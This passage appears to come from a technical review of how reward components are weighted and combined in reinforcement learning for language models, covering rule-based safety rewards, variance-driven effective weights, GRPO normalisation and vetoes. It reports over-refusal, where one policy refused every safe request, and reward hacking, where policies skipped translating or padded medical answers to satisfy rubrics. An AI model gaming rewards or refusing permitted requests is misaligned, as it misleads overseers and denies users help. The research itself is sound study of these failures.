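| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-data policy never produced disallowed content, but it refused about one safe request in seven. For example, it apologised and declined when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The rule-based policy was slightly less safe but answered nearly every request it should have. Its F1 lead over the human-data policy is much too large to be noise. Its lead over the helpful-only policy is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance.

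F1 also involves a choice of weights, since it treats the two rates symmetrically. On these figures, a developer who considers an unsafe response more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal should prefer the human-data policy. OpenAI (2024) reported the two measures separately in the system card for its later reasoning model o1, so readers can apply their own weights.

The rules improve safety more clearly on harder prompts. The researchers took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and graded the answers with several automated tools. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged 85.7% of the helpful-only policy's responses safe, compared with 95.2% for the rule-based policy and 98.8% for the human-data policy. The three policies scored about the same on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

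These results don't show that a language model judges safety better than people do, because the two safety-trained policies differed in more than their graders. They also learned to imitate different example answers before reinforcement learning, and the human ratings went through a preference model while the automated marks went straight into the reward.

### The model that refused everything

The human-data policy in the table was a second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the test set, and so also had a perfect safety score.

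Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the mix of responses that annotators had collected. The researchers had asked for varied responses to each prompt but had not said how many safe prompts should include a refusal as an example of a bad answer, and only a third did. Since the data had equal numbers of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The preference model learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer, and reinforcement learning exploited the mistake. The safety data made up only about 1% of the preference model's comparisons.

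To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to every safe prompt with one of about 50 handwritten refusals. Training with the corrected preference model produced the policy that refused one safe request in seven.

The problem arose because annotators were rarely shown a helpful answer alongside a needless refusal, not because they rated badly. Comparisons labelled by a language model could have the same gap, so the episode is better evidence against teaching a detailed policy through a pooled preference model than against human judgment. The fault was also expensive to discover because it appeared only after a full run of reinforcement learning. When the reward includes rules, the grader penalises a needless refusal whenever the model being trained writes one, however rare such refusals were in earlier data.

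The researchers also tried training on only 518 human-labelled safety responses, as many as the rule-based method had used. On a smaller policy model, F1 fell to 81.5%, compared with 94.1% with the rule-based method. They call this a rough comparison because different people had labelled the two sets. The rule-based method also used its labels only to check a grader whose questions already contained the safety policy, whereas the preference model had to learn that policy from the labelled examples.

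### Changing the weights, the human term and the grader

Mu and colleagues ran their ablations, which change one component at a time, on the smaller policy. The appendix's column headings for safety and over-refusal rates appear to be swapped, so the table below reports F1, which a swap would not change, and the share of hard refusals in the ideal style.

| Reward | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|
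| Fitted weights | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights, unit scale | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights, tenfold scale | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Rules only on safety prompts | 92.7 | 74.4% |

For the hand-set weights, the researchers ignored the individual propositions and gave points to the five classes: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with minor faults of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable one or an illogical one, and −1 for one with disallowed content. They tested these values both unchanged and multiplied by ten. Both versions led to more over-refusal than the fitted weights did. With the tenfold values, the model was about as safe as the human-data policy and refused far fewer safe requests.

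The F1 differences are about the size of the standard errors, so they are weak evidence that fitting the weights beats a sensible guess. The runs differ much more clearly in the style column. At unit scale, an ideal refusal earns only two-thirds of a point more than one with minor faults, which was probably too little to outweigh the preference model's higher scores for other kinds of refusal. At tenfold scale, the difference is 6.7 points, and most refusals came out in the right style. A designer choosing weights by hand would have needed several training runs to find a workable scale, while fitting finds one from the preference model's scores.

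The last row comes closest to testing the effect of the human share. The researchers removed the human-trained score from safety-related prompts only. The resulting policy over-refused slightly more, but again the difference in F1 was within the noise. The measures reported for this run cover refusals and unsafe content, which the rules specify. They would not show whether safe answers had become dull or badly organised, so the result is not good evidence that the human term hardly matters.

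The preference model still matters as a starting point, and the researchers tested the rules with three of them. Adding rules raised F1 from 89.9 to 94.1 with the helpful-only model, from 85.7 to 93.9 with the one that included human safety ratings, and from 87.7 to 94.2 with one trained on outdated safety data. In the last two cases the example answers and prompts stayed the same, so the change in reward accounts for the gain. With the rules added, the results for three quite different preference models were within half a point of each other, as fitting to the total should achieve.

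Smaller graders made the policy refuse more. The smallest answered only 44% of the propositions correctly on the hand-labelled set, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its mistakes mattered most on prompts the policy should have answered, where the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons, compared with 5% on prompts that called for a hard refusal. Safety stayed roughly constant across grader sizes, so a developer who tracked only unsafe responses would not have noticed that the grader was failing.

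The fitted weights determine only which response to a given prompt scores higher. The balance between safety and over-refusal also depended on the mix of prompts, which set how much practice the policy got on each kind. More prompts calling for hard refusals made the policy safer but more prone to over-refusal. Soft refusals were poor in style at first, when prompts calling for them were about a quarter as common as prompts to answer. Making the two kinds of prompt roughly equal in number improved the style without harming the other measures.

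### How far the method extends

The ablation results depend on an evaluation that uses much of the same grading method as the training. The test prompts were new, and the evaluation converted the grader's probabilities into yes-or-no answers without using the fitted weights. But the grader judged the same propositions, so if it missed some veiled form of harmful advice during training, it would probably miss it in the test too. The human evaluation and Llama Guard are less vulnerable to this problem, and both ranked the three large policies in the same order on safety, but neither covered the ablations.

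The rules were also narrow. Mu and colleagues wrote a simplified policy for four kinds of content, and most of its propositions concern features that are easy to recognise, such as an apology or an insult. They expected rules to be harder to define for subjective tasks, such as writing a high-quality essay. For these tasks, they suggest using rules for what is easy to check, such as a ban on slang, and a model trained on human preferences for overall coherence. They had combined the two in a similar way on safe requests, where the rules discouraged refusals and the preference model helped to judge the answer, but they left essays and other non-safety tasks to future work.

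Essays would be a problem for the fitting step as well as for the grader. The hinge loss needs pairs of responses in a known order. A safety policy provides that order without anyone having to compare the responses, because it ranks a neutral refusal above a judgmental one, and both above a response that provides malware. No comparable policy exists for ranking a vivid essay with a loose argument against a dull one with a tight argument. Someone would have to read both and choose, so the weights on the rules would depend on overall human judgments after all.

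## Why the written weight is not the real weight

The coefficient a designer puts in front of a component is its nominal weight. Its effective weight is its actual influence on which responses training reinforces, and this also depends on how much the component's scores vary between responses to the same prompt. The hand-set rule points that Mu and colleagues tried had little effect on refusal style until the researchers multiplied them all by ten. Influence can also shift while the weights stay the same, if one component's scores spread out more than another's.

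### How spread becomes influence

Take a composite reward with two components, R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂. GRPO compares each response with the group's average, so only deviations from the average matter. If the two scores of a response deviate by d₁ and d₂, R deviates by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. The square of this is w₁²d₁² + w₂²d₂² + 2w₁w₂d₁d₂. Averaged over the responses, a squared deviation is the variance (the square of the standard deviation). The average of d₁d₂ is the covariance, which is positive when the two scores tend to rise together. For any number of components:

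Var(R) = sum of wᵢ² × Var(sᵢ) + sum over pairs of 2wᵢwⱼ × Cov(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Designers of psychological tests faced this problem long before developers of language models did. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) cites a 1968 textbook for the formula and a 1938 paper for an early attempt at a correction.

Suppose a designer gives a rubric score a weight of 0.8 and a human-preference score a weight of 0.2, and the two scores are uncorrelated.

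| | Rubric | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation within the group | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Contribution to the variance | 0.0016 | 0.0400 |
| Share of the variance | 4% | 96% |
| Share if the designer standardises both scores first | 94% | 6% |

Standardising a score means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that its standard deviation becomes 1. The contributions are then 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the rubric dominates.

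Shares of variance exaggerate the imbalance somewhat because they square the ratio between the two terms' spreads. In the unstandardised sum, the human term typically moves the total five times as far as the rubric term does. If both scores are normally distributed, the total ranks a random pair of responses the same way as the human score about 94% of the time and the same way as the rubric about 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%. To give the rubric the four-to-one influence that the nominal weights suggest, the designer would have to set its weight to roughly 0.988 and the human weight to 0.012.

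A rubric score can plausibly have a standard deviation of 0.05. Ten equally weighted criteria produce it if every response meets nine of them and half the responses meet the tenth. Designers can also overestimate the spread by measuring it across a whole dataset, where much of the variation comes from some prompts being harder than others. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that, in groups of eight responses, differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for only 16% of a rubric reward's variance on medical prompts and 18% on science prompts. The standard deviation that GRPO uses was therefore about 40% of the full-dataset figure.

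*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in a model trained to transcribe document pages, using a reward with 34 automated terms and no human score. Within ten steps of one run, the term for text formatting became the largest single influence on how responses were ranked. The table term's contribution fell by half, and the model became worse at tables.

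### When every response passes

If a fraction p of responses pass a pass-or-fail criterion, its variance is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the responses pass, 0.0475 when 95% pass, and zero when all pass. A criterion that every response passes is saturated. It adds the same amount to every score, so raising its weight from 1 to 1,000 doesn't change the differences between scores. The same is true of a criterion that every response fails. Rangapur and colleagues note that if all the responses to a chart page fail in the same way, no choice of weights can produce a training signal from that page.

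A saturated criterion can still reduce the influence of the other criteria in the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues' formula divides by the sum of all the weights, including those of criteria that no longer distinguish the responses. In the ten-criterion rubric above, deleting the nine saturated criteria would raise the rubric score's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.5. With the nominal weights still at 0.8 and 0.2, the rubric's share of the variance would rise from 4% to 80%. Adding easy criteria to a rubric therefore gives the other parts of the reward more influence.

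When the main component saturates, a minor one can supply the entire training signal. If all the responses in a group have the same rubric score, a human-preference term with a weight of 0.01 alone decides their order, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the differences as large as they would be with a weight of 1. *CONCUR* (2026) identifies the same problem in combining main and auxiliary rewards, and finds that reducing the auxiliary weight does not fix it. Because pass rates change during training, effective weights drift even when nominal weights are constant, so some designers change the nominal weights as criteria saturate.

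### Why GRPO's own normalisation does not help

GRPO already divides by a standard deviation, which might seem to solve the problem. But it does so after adding the components:

advantage = [0.8 × (rubric − mean rubric) + 0.2 × (human − mean human)] / standard deviation of R

Rescaling the whole reward does not change the relative influence of its two components. Both are divided by the same number, about 0.204 in the example, so the human term remains five times as influential as the automated one.

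Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, describe the denominator as a scaling coefficient shared by the whole group. They propose building it from correlations instead, so that a reward with a large scale no longer dominates it. In tests on code generation, this raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.8 to 4.2 points over GRPO. However, a new denominator changes only how strongly one prompt counts relative to another, not the components' relative influence within each prompt.

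Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved how closely GRPO's advantage follows each component. For uncorrelated components, with any weights already multiplied in:

correlation of component i with the advantage = standard deviation of component i / standard deviation of the total

With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the same ratio as in the example, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

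The researchers then trained small models to translate English, adding together automated scores for accuracy and readability. With standard GRPO, a Llama model learned to raise the readability score by not translating. On the English-to-Chinese task, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese after training, up from 14.7% before. When the researchers standardised each score separately, the share after training was 5.6%.

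That comparison overstates the benefit when the reward has no such obvious loophole. After the researchers added a penalty for output in the wrong language, the figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%. A GPT-4o-mini judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the model trained with separate standardisation.

Removing GRPO's division doesn't fix this either, because the components stay in the same proportions. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) trained a model to call software tools using a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls, but none of its test outputs had the required format, compared with 76% when the division was kept.

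### Fixed ranges

The simplest remedy is to put every component on a fixed range, usually 0 to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Rescaling each component by its range gives the components the same units but not the same spread. One rubric may use the whole range while another gives nearly every response between 0.85 and 0.95. The choice of endpoints also changes each component's influence without changing its written weight. If the designer assumes a ten-point range for the human-preference score, its standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.1, and the rubric supplies 80% of the variance in the running example. With a four-point range, the human term supplies 61%.

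A designer can instead divide by a standard deviation measured once, before training. Ichihara and colleagues took fixed means and standard deviations from an older translation dataset and saw no reward hacking, although standardising within each group did slightly better. They concluded that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group. The method requires a preliminary pass over the data. They also found that the statistics differed between kinds of text, which made learning unstable. The constants can also go out of date as the policy improves and criteria saturate.

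### Standardising each component

*MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* both standardise the components before adding them. In GDPO, the designer can also put a weight on each one:

advantage = sum of wᵢ × (sᵢ − group mean of sᵢ) / group standard deviation of sᵢ

GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable as the number of components grows. MO-GRPO gives every component a weight of 1. If its K components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original scale, so a preference model that scores from −3 to 3 would have the same influence as one that scores from 0 to 100.

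Standardising first also preserves some information that GRPO discards. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two pass-or-fail criteria. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages whether one response passes both criteria and the other passes neither, or they differ on only one criterion. Liu and colleagues point out that, before the batch step, GDPO's advantages are twice as large in the first case.

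On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. A larger model gained 1.7 and 0.6 points, respectively. The advantage seems to depend on the rewards. When Hu and colleagues compared the methods on code generation with seven automated rewards, GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. All seven rewards already lay between 0 and 1, which may have left less for GDPO to correct.

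Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, applied the same idea inside a rubric. They sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. Under the ordinary weighted sum, dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominated. The total score kept rising, but scores on the conciseness criteria fell because the policy met more criteria by adding redundant material. The researchers then standardised the score for each dimension and gave the dimensions equal weight. Over the last third of training, the average score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 67.4 to 72.5. On HealthBench, where the training rubrics were already better balanced, it rose from 53.8 to 55.7.

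Only one of these experiments, by Ichihara and colleagues, standardised a preference reward model alongside an automated rule. The preference model tends to favour long answers, while the rule rewarded staying close to a reference length. With standard GRPO, a Qwen model's preference score rose from 5.55 to 5.81 while its length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. With both components standardised, the scores were 5.51 and 0.44. The researchers consider it best to stay near the starting point when two important rewards conflict. A developer who mainly wanted better answers might instead conclude that the length rule had cancelled the preference model's influence.

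### The costs of standardising

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. Suppose eight responses all deserve full marks, but the LLM judge wrongly fails one of them on a criterion worth a hundredth of the rubric. Seven responses score 1.00 and one scores 0.99. After standardising, that response has a rubric score of −2.65, exactly as if it had lost every mark. Under a plain weighted sum with a human-preference score, the error would hardly matter. GRPO also divides the total reward by its standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, under this division, the lower bound on the noise in the training update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so if the variance falls to a tenth, the bound becomes ten times as high.

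Standardising works particularly badly for penalties on rare faults. These penalties are zero for most responses, so a single violation stands out once the term is standardised. When Rangapur and colleagues tried this, the policy stopped using formatting markup altogether, which avoided the penalty for wrong formatting. The formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell with it. They then designed a version that leaves penalties out of the standardising, sets a minimum for the standard deviation, limits extreme values, and blends the result with GRPO's ordinary advantage. This version improved the balance on stored groups of responses, but they did not train a model with it.

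Standardising also makes the relative weight of the components vary from prompt to prompt. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect multiplies each reward's weight by 1 divided by its standard deviation on that prompt. If rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 on one prompt and 0.25 on another, one rubric point counts five times as much on the first. This matters most for continuous scores, because a pass-or-fail reward has almost the same standard deviation whenever it varies at all within a group of four.

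Controlling each reward's share of the variance doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. In a mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens (word-pieces). The length reward was much easier to earn, and training raised it to its maximum within about 100 steps. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers ran over the limit, even with GDPO, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better.

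*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, similarly argues from four failed runs with separate normalisation that secondary rewards should depend on correctness rather than count equally with it. The runs are weak evidence against standardising in general, since one crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

### Counting the same quality twice

Standardising the criteria gives them equal variances but does not remove the covariance between them. Suppose the warfarin rubric includes the bleeding warning twice in different words, plus one unrelated criterion, and all three have the same weight and spread. The two versions of the warning always pass or fail together, so they act as one criterion with double the weight. Together they account for four-fifths of the variance in the total score, compared with half if the warning had appeared once.

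Criteria often overlap even in carefully designed rubrics. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) describes a rubric with five criteria meant to capture distinct qualities. Across 210 attempts, the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. If a developer standardised and added five such criteria, about 71% of the total score's variance would come from the covariance terms. Correlations among responses to a single prompt might be lower, since the 210 attempts were pooled across prompts.

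Redundant criteria can also undermine safeguards. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits criteria during training to prevent reward hacking. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of omission, the requirement is left out entirely only 12.5% of the time. For such rubrics, *Rubric Dropout* proposes grouping similar criteria and omitting each group as a whole.

A human-preference score usually overlaps with the rubric as well, because people tend to prefer accurate and complete answers. Xia and colleagues argue that adding the score directly rewards these qualities twice. They keep only the part that the rubric does not predict. With a single rubric score and both scores standardised, their calculation reduces to:

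new human term = (human − ρ × rubric) / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. A response that people like only as much as its rubric score predicts gets zero from this term, while one that they like more than predicted gets a positive value. In chat training with a rubric and a preference reward model, this generally produced better responses than either signal alone or a simple combination of both.

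Whether double counting is a mistake depends on what the designer meant by the weights. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if the weights express how much each raw score is worth, correlation between the scores needs no correction. An accurate answer that people also like then deserves credit for both. But if the human term is meant to capture what the rubric misses, its weight should apply only to the part of the human score that the rubric does not explain.

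Removing the overlap between rewards can also turn a positive weight negative. Olaleye and colleagues tested whitening, which transforms correlated rewards into uncorrelated ones before adding them. For two standardised rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, they prove that the lighter reward's effective weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). If a rubric score has a weight of 0.8 and a human-preference score has a weight of 0.2, the threshold is only 0.47. Above it, the human-preference score would count against the responses people liked. In a mathematics run where two automated rewards were almost identical, whitening reduced the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13. On tool-calling tasks with three or four rewards, it raised the training reward by just under 4% but did not improve accuracy on new examples.

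Other methods adjust the weights directly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates criterion weights from the covariances. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives more weight to criteria that separate the current responses and less to those that duplicate others, then combines the result with the designer's importance weights. It needs the designer's weights because scores on a trivial criterion can still vary a great deal.

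### Training on one group of criteria at a time

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) introduces ARL-RR, a method that avoids adding different kinds of criteria together. It sorts a rubric into five groups: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each stage of training, the reward is the usual rubric score, calculated from only one group's criteria.

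They argue that a weighted sum of all the groups shrinks the reward's variance. If every group has variance σ² and no correlation exceeds ρ, then:

Var(R) < σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × sum of βₘ²]

where βₘ is group m's share of the total weight. With five equal shares and correlations below 0.5, the sum has less than 60% of a single group's variance. On HealthBench prompts, they measured an average variance of 0.10 for the summed reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups.

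The spread does shrink, but this probably explains little of the method's success. The method's version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a smaller spread alone does not change the advantages. More likely, the method works because it keeps opposite strengths from cancelling out in a sum. An accurate but incomplete response can tie with a complete but inaccurate one when their scores are summed, whereas a stage devoted to accuracy separates them clearly. The theorem also assumes equal variances, but the rubric and human-preference scores in the running example have very different variances.

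ARL-RR outscored the ordinary weighted sum on HealthBench by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100 for all four sizes of Qwen3 model. The same Qwen3-32B model graded both training and test responses, which might have favoured policies that fit its particular biases. But ARL-RR still led by one to three points when smaller Qwen models graded the training responses and the 32B model graded only the test responses. Training was also faster because the judge had fewer criteria to check at each step. For the 4B model, a step took 120 seconds instead of 260.

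With this method, a developer chooses how long to train on each group and in what order, instead of choosing weights. While the policy trains on communication quality, the reward does not penalise a loss of accuracy. Different orders gave different results, so Lan and colleagues added a search that tries each group on a sample of the data before choosing the next stage. With a 30% sample, this raised the 4B model's score from 0.712 to 0.746 and lengthened training by about 30%. Over 15 stages, the search chose each of the five groups exactly three times, so the gain came from the order alone. A developer could also give a human-preference score its own stages, but the experiments used only rubric marks from an LLM judge.

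## Weighted sums, vetoes, constraints and moving weights

Standardising the components, or training on them in turns, changes how much each one counts. Designers must also decide whether a high score on one component should make up for a low score on another. A weighted sum always allows this, but other rules restrict it, for instance by cancelling the reward for a response that fails an essential criterion, or by raising the weight of whatever the policy still does badly.

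### What a weighted sum allows

For any number of components, the rule is:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The ratio between two weights sets the exchange rate between their scores. With a weight of 0.7 on the rubric score and 0.3 on the human-preference score, a response that loses 0.10 on the rubric can make up for it by gaining about 0.23 on the preference score. The rate is the same whether the rubric score falls from 1.0 to 0.9 or from 0.2 to 0.1.

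The same exchange happens inside a rubric. The warfarin rubric weights the warning about bleeding at 1.0, naming paracetamol at 0.7 and listing signs of bleeding at 0.3. A response that gives only the warning scores 0.5, and so does one that meets only the other two criteria, although the second never tells the patient that the combination is risky.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy exploited this in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of criteria written for each prompt and marked by an LLM judge. They then measured "coverage" and "appropriateness" on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's own criteria for each example, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.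 During training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The likely cause is that some criteria are much easier to meet than others. A reminder to drink fluids earns the same reward as a correct decision about urgency if both have the same weight, but even an untrained model can write the reminder. The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

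The one alternative set of rubric weights tested did not solve the problem: appropriateness ended at 25.3. A better set may exist. Halving the limit on response length made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1, so length alone does not explain the fall. In a separate comparison across four domains, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

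A second limitation of weighted sums is geometric. Suppose the policy can answer a medical question in three ways: with full detail but no warmth, warmly but with little detail, or with moderate detail and warmth.

| | Leaflet | Warm | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Human-preference score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum, 0.7 rubric and 0.3 human | **0.69** | 0.41 | 0.50 |
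| Sum, 0.5 each | **0.55** | **0.55** | 0.50 |
| Sum, 0.3 rubric and 0.7 human | 0.41 | **0.69** | 0.50 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.5** |
| Product of the two scores | 0.18 | 0.18 | **0.25** |

All three answers are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other available answer is better on one score without being worse on the other. But no choice of weights makes the balanced answer win. On a graph with one score on each axis, it lies below the straight line between the other two, so the front has a dent (it is non-convex). A weighted sum can select only points on or outside such lines. If the balanced answer scored 0.6 on both, it would win whenever the rubric's weight was between about 0.43 and 0.57.

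The dent matters more for individual answers than for averages. A policy that wrote the leaflet half the time and the warm answer the other half would average 0.55 on both scores, which is better than always writing the balanced answer, but no patient would receive a balanced answer.

### Leaving the weighing to the judge

The alternative that Gunjal and colleagues tested has no explicit weights. The judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating:

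R = judge's overall rating of the response, given the prompt and all the criteria

A judge can decide that no amount of general advice makes up for a missed emergency, which a sum with fixed weights cannot express. However, the designer no longer knows how much weight each criterion gets against the others, and this may vary from prompt to prompt.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 responses per prompt, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As described earlier, the judge saw the criteria and their importance labels when giving an overall rating, and this rating performed slightly better than the explicit sum. The researchers concluded that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle".

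The advantage depended on the judge having the criteria. In an experiment on a thousand HealthBench prompts, a policy trained on overall ratings scored 35.9% when the judge had a rubric and 23.9% when it didn't. The importance labels mattered less: policies scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without them, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the main test responses, and Mahmoud and colleagues later found that this judge gives a lot of undeserved credit. The small gap between the two ways of aggregating is therefore weak evidence.

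*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides stronger support because its evaluation used a different judge and separate criteria. With the medical criteria unchanged, replacing the sum with an overall rating raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.7 and coverage from 32.1 to 34.9. The change helped much less in science, where criteria may require a full derivation. The researchers think this is because a long list of demanding criteria is too much for a judge to assess all at once.

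Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, found the opposite. They used eight measures of quality for every prompt, such as correctness and fluency, and compared an equal-weight average of the eight scores with one overall score. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 48.5 with the average and 45.6 with the overall score. The largest difference was in instruction following, at 73.8 against 66.9. For Qwen3-8B, the two methods were almost level at 62.2 and 61.7.

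Zhi and colleagues argue that an overall score obscures the specific things the policy should learn. That cannot be the full explanation, since the policy receives a single number either way. More likely, averaging eight marks helps because the average has finer gradations and less noise than one rating. The two medical studies used long lists of criteria tailored to each prompt, and a sum could overcount the many easy items on them. A list of eight broad qualities has fewer such items for a policy to exploit.

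### Reshaping the scores before adding them

A designer can keep the sum but make each score count for less once it is good enough. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed doing this with the logarithm of the sigmoid function:

R = sum of log sigmoid(rᵢ − reference valueᵢ)

Each reference value is a score that the designer considers good for that prompt. The sigmoid of the difference between the response's score and this value can be read as the probability that the response is good in that respect. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so R works like a soft "and". If the qualities are independent, R is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect.

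Suppose response A is 4 points above the reference for helpfulness and 2 points below it for harmlessness, while response B is 1 point above it for helpfulness and equal to it for harmlessness. A scores higher under a plain sum, 2 to 1, but the transformation changes the scores to −2.15 for A and −1.01 for B, so B scores higher. After the transformation, a small improvement in A's harmlessness raises its score about 49 times as much as an equal improvement in its helpfulness.

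This rule still allows trade-offs, but as one score gets worse, the other must rise by more to offset each further drop. It also still gives a terrible response a lower score than a bad one. Its weakness is that it depends on the designer's choice of reference value. If the value is too low, nearly every response falls on the flat part of the curve and the scores barely differ. If it is too high, the curve is close to a straight line and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum. Wang and colleagues combined two preference reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so they did not test the rule on a mixture of human and automated scores.

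A related choice for rubrics is how to turn the judge's confidence into a score. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from the log-probability that the judge answers "yes" to a criterion minus the log-probability that it answers "no". A judge is more decisive about some criteria than others, so meeting one criterion may raise this score by 30 points and meeting another by only 10. With equal weights, the first criterion then counts three times as much as the second.

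They compared several transformations by how often each put a whole group of responses in the correct order, meaning the order given by the number of criteria each response truly met. With Mistral-7B as the judge and one set of labelled rubrics, the raw scores ordered 75.3% of groups correctly and the sigmoid of the scores 74.6%. Pass-or-fail marks ordered only 31.4% correctly, partly because they produce many ties. Rescaling the criteria so that each had the same average gain lowered the raw scores' result to 70.3%, because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

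Fan and colleagues instead clip each score at a typical low and a typical high value for the current group. This limits how far one extreme score can move the total, and it gave the best rankings among the methods they compared. Unlike the log-sigmoid, though, clipping penalises a disastrous failure no more than a typical one. Their ground truth also counts every criterion equally, so the result shows how to calculate a sum accurately from a noisy judge, but not whether a sum is the right rule.

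### Switches, vetoes and minimum rules

A stricter approach is to stop some failures from being offset at all. An early example is Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues describe two preference reward models trained on people's comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A switch determined which score became the reward:

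R = safety score, if the prompt was likely to provoke unsafe answers or the safety score was below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

On an ordinary prompt, only helpfulness determines whether a response with a safety score of 0.16 ranks above or below one with 0.99. Below the threshold, helpfulness has no effect on the score. Because the switch puts scores from two different models in one ranking, a harmless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 can rank below an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14.

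A veto avoids this by reducing the whole reward to zero. *CARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, writes it as a product:

R = rubric score × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₘ

Each v is 1 if the response passes a particular check and 0 if it fails. CARE uses this formula for checks designed to resist reward hacking, so that a response that games the rubric gets no reward. Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* had earlier used a similar rule, in which failing a critical dimension cancels the reward from the others.

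Vetoes differ in how much credit they cancel. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, combines a rubric score with a reward for the correct final answer. If the verifier confirms a serious pitfall, the response loses credit for both. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) handles critical violations, such as endless repetition or a switch of language, separately from the ordinary criteria, and the checks in both papers are automated.

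*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared Huang and colleagues' released model with its starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The released model scored higher on several tests of open-ended writing and chat but lower on two tests of instruction following. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the veto, because the training data and many other parts of the reward also contributed to the result.

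Vetoes make the judge's errors more damaging. If a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly fails a good response on each one 5% of the time, independently, about 23% of good responses get a reward of zero. In a weighted sum, each error would reduce the reward by only that criterion's share.

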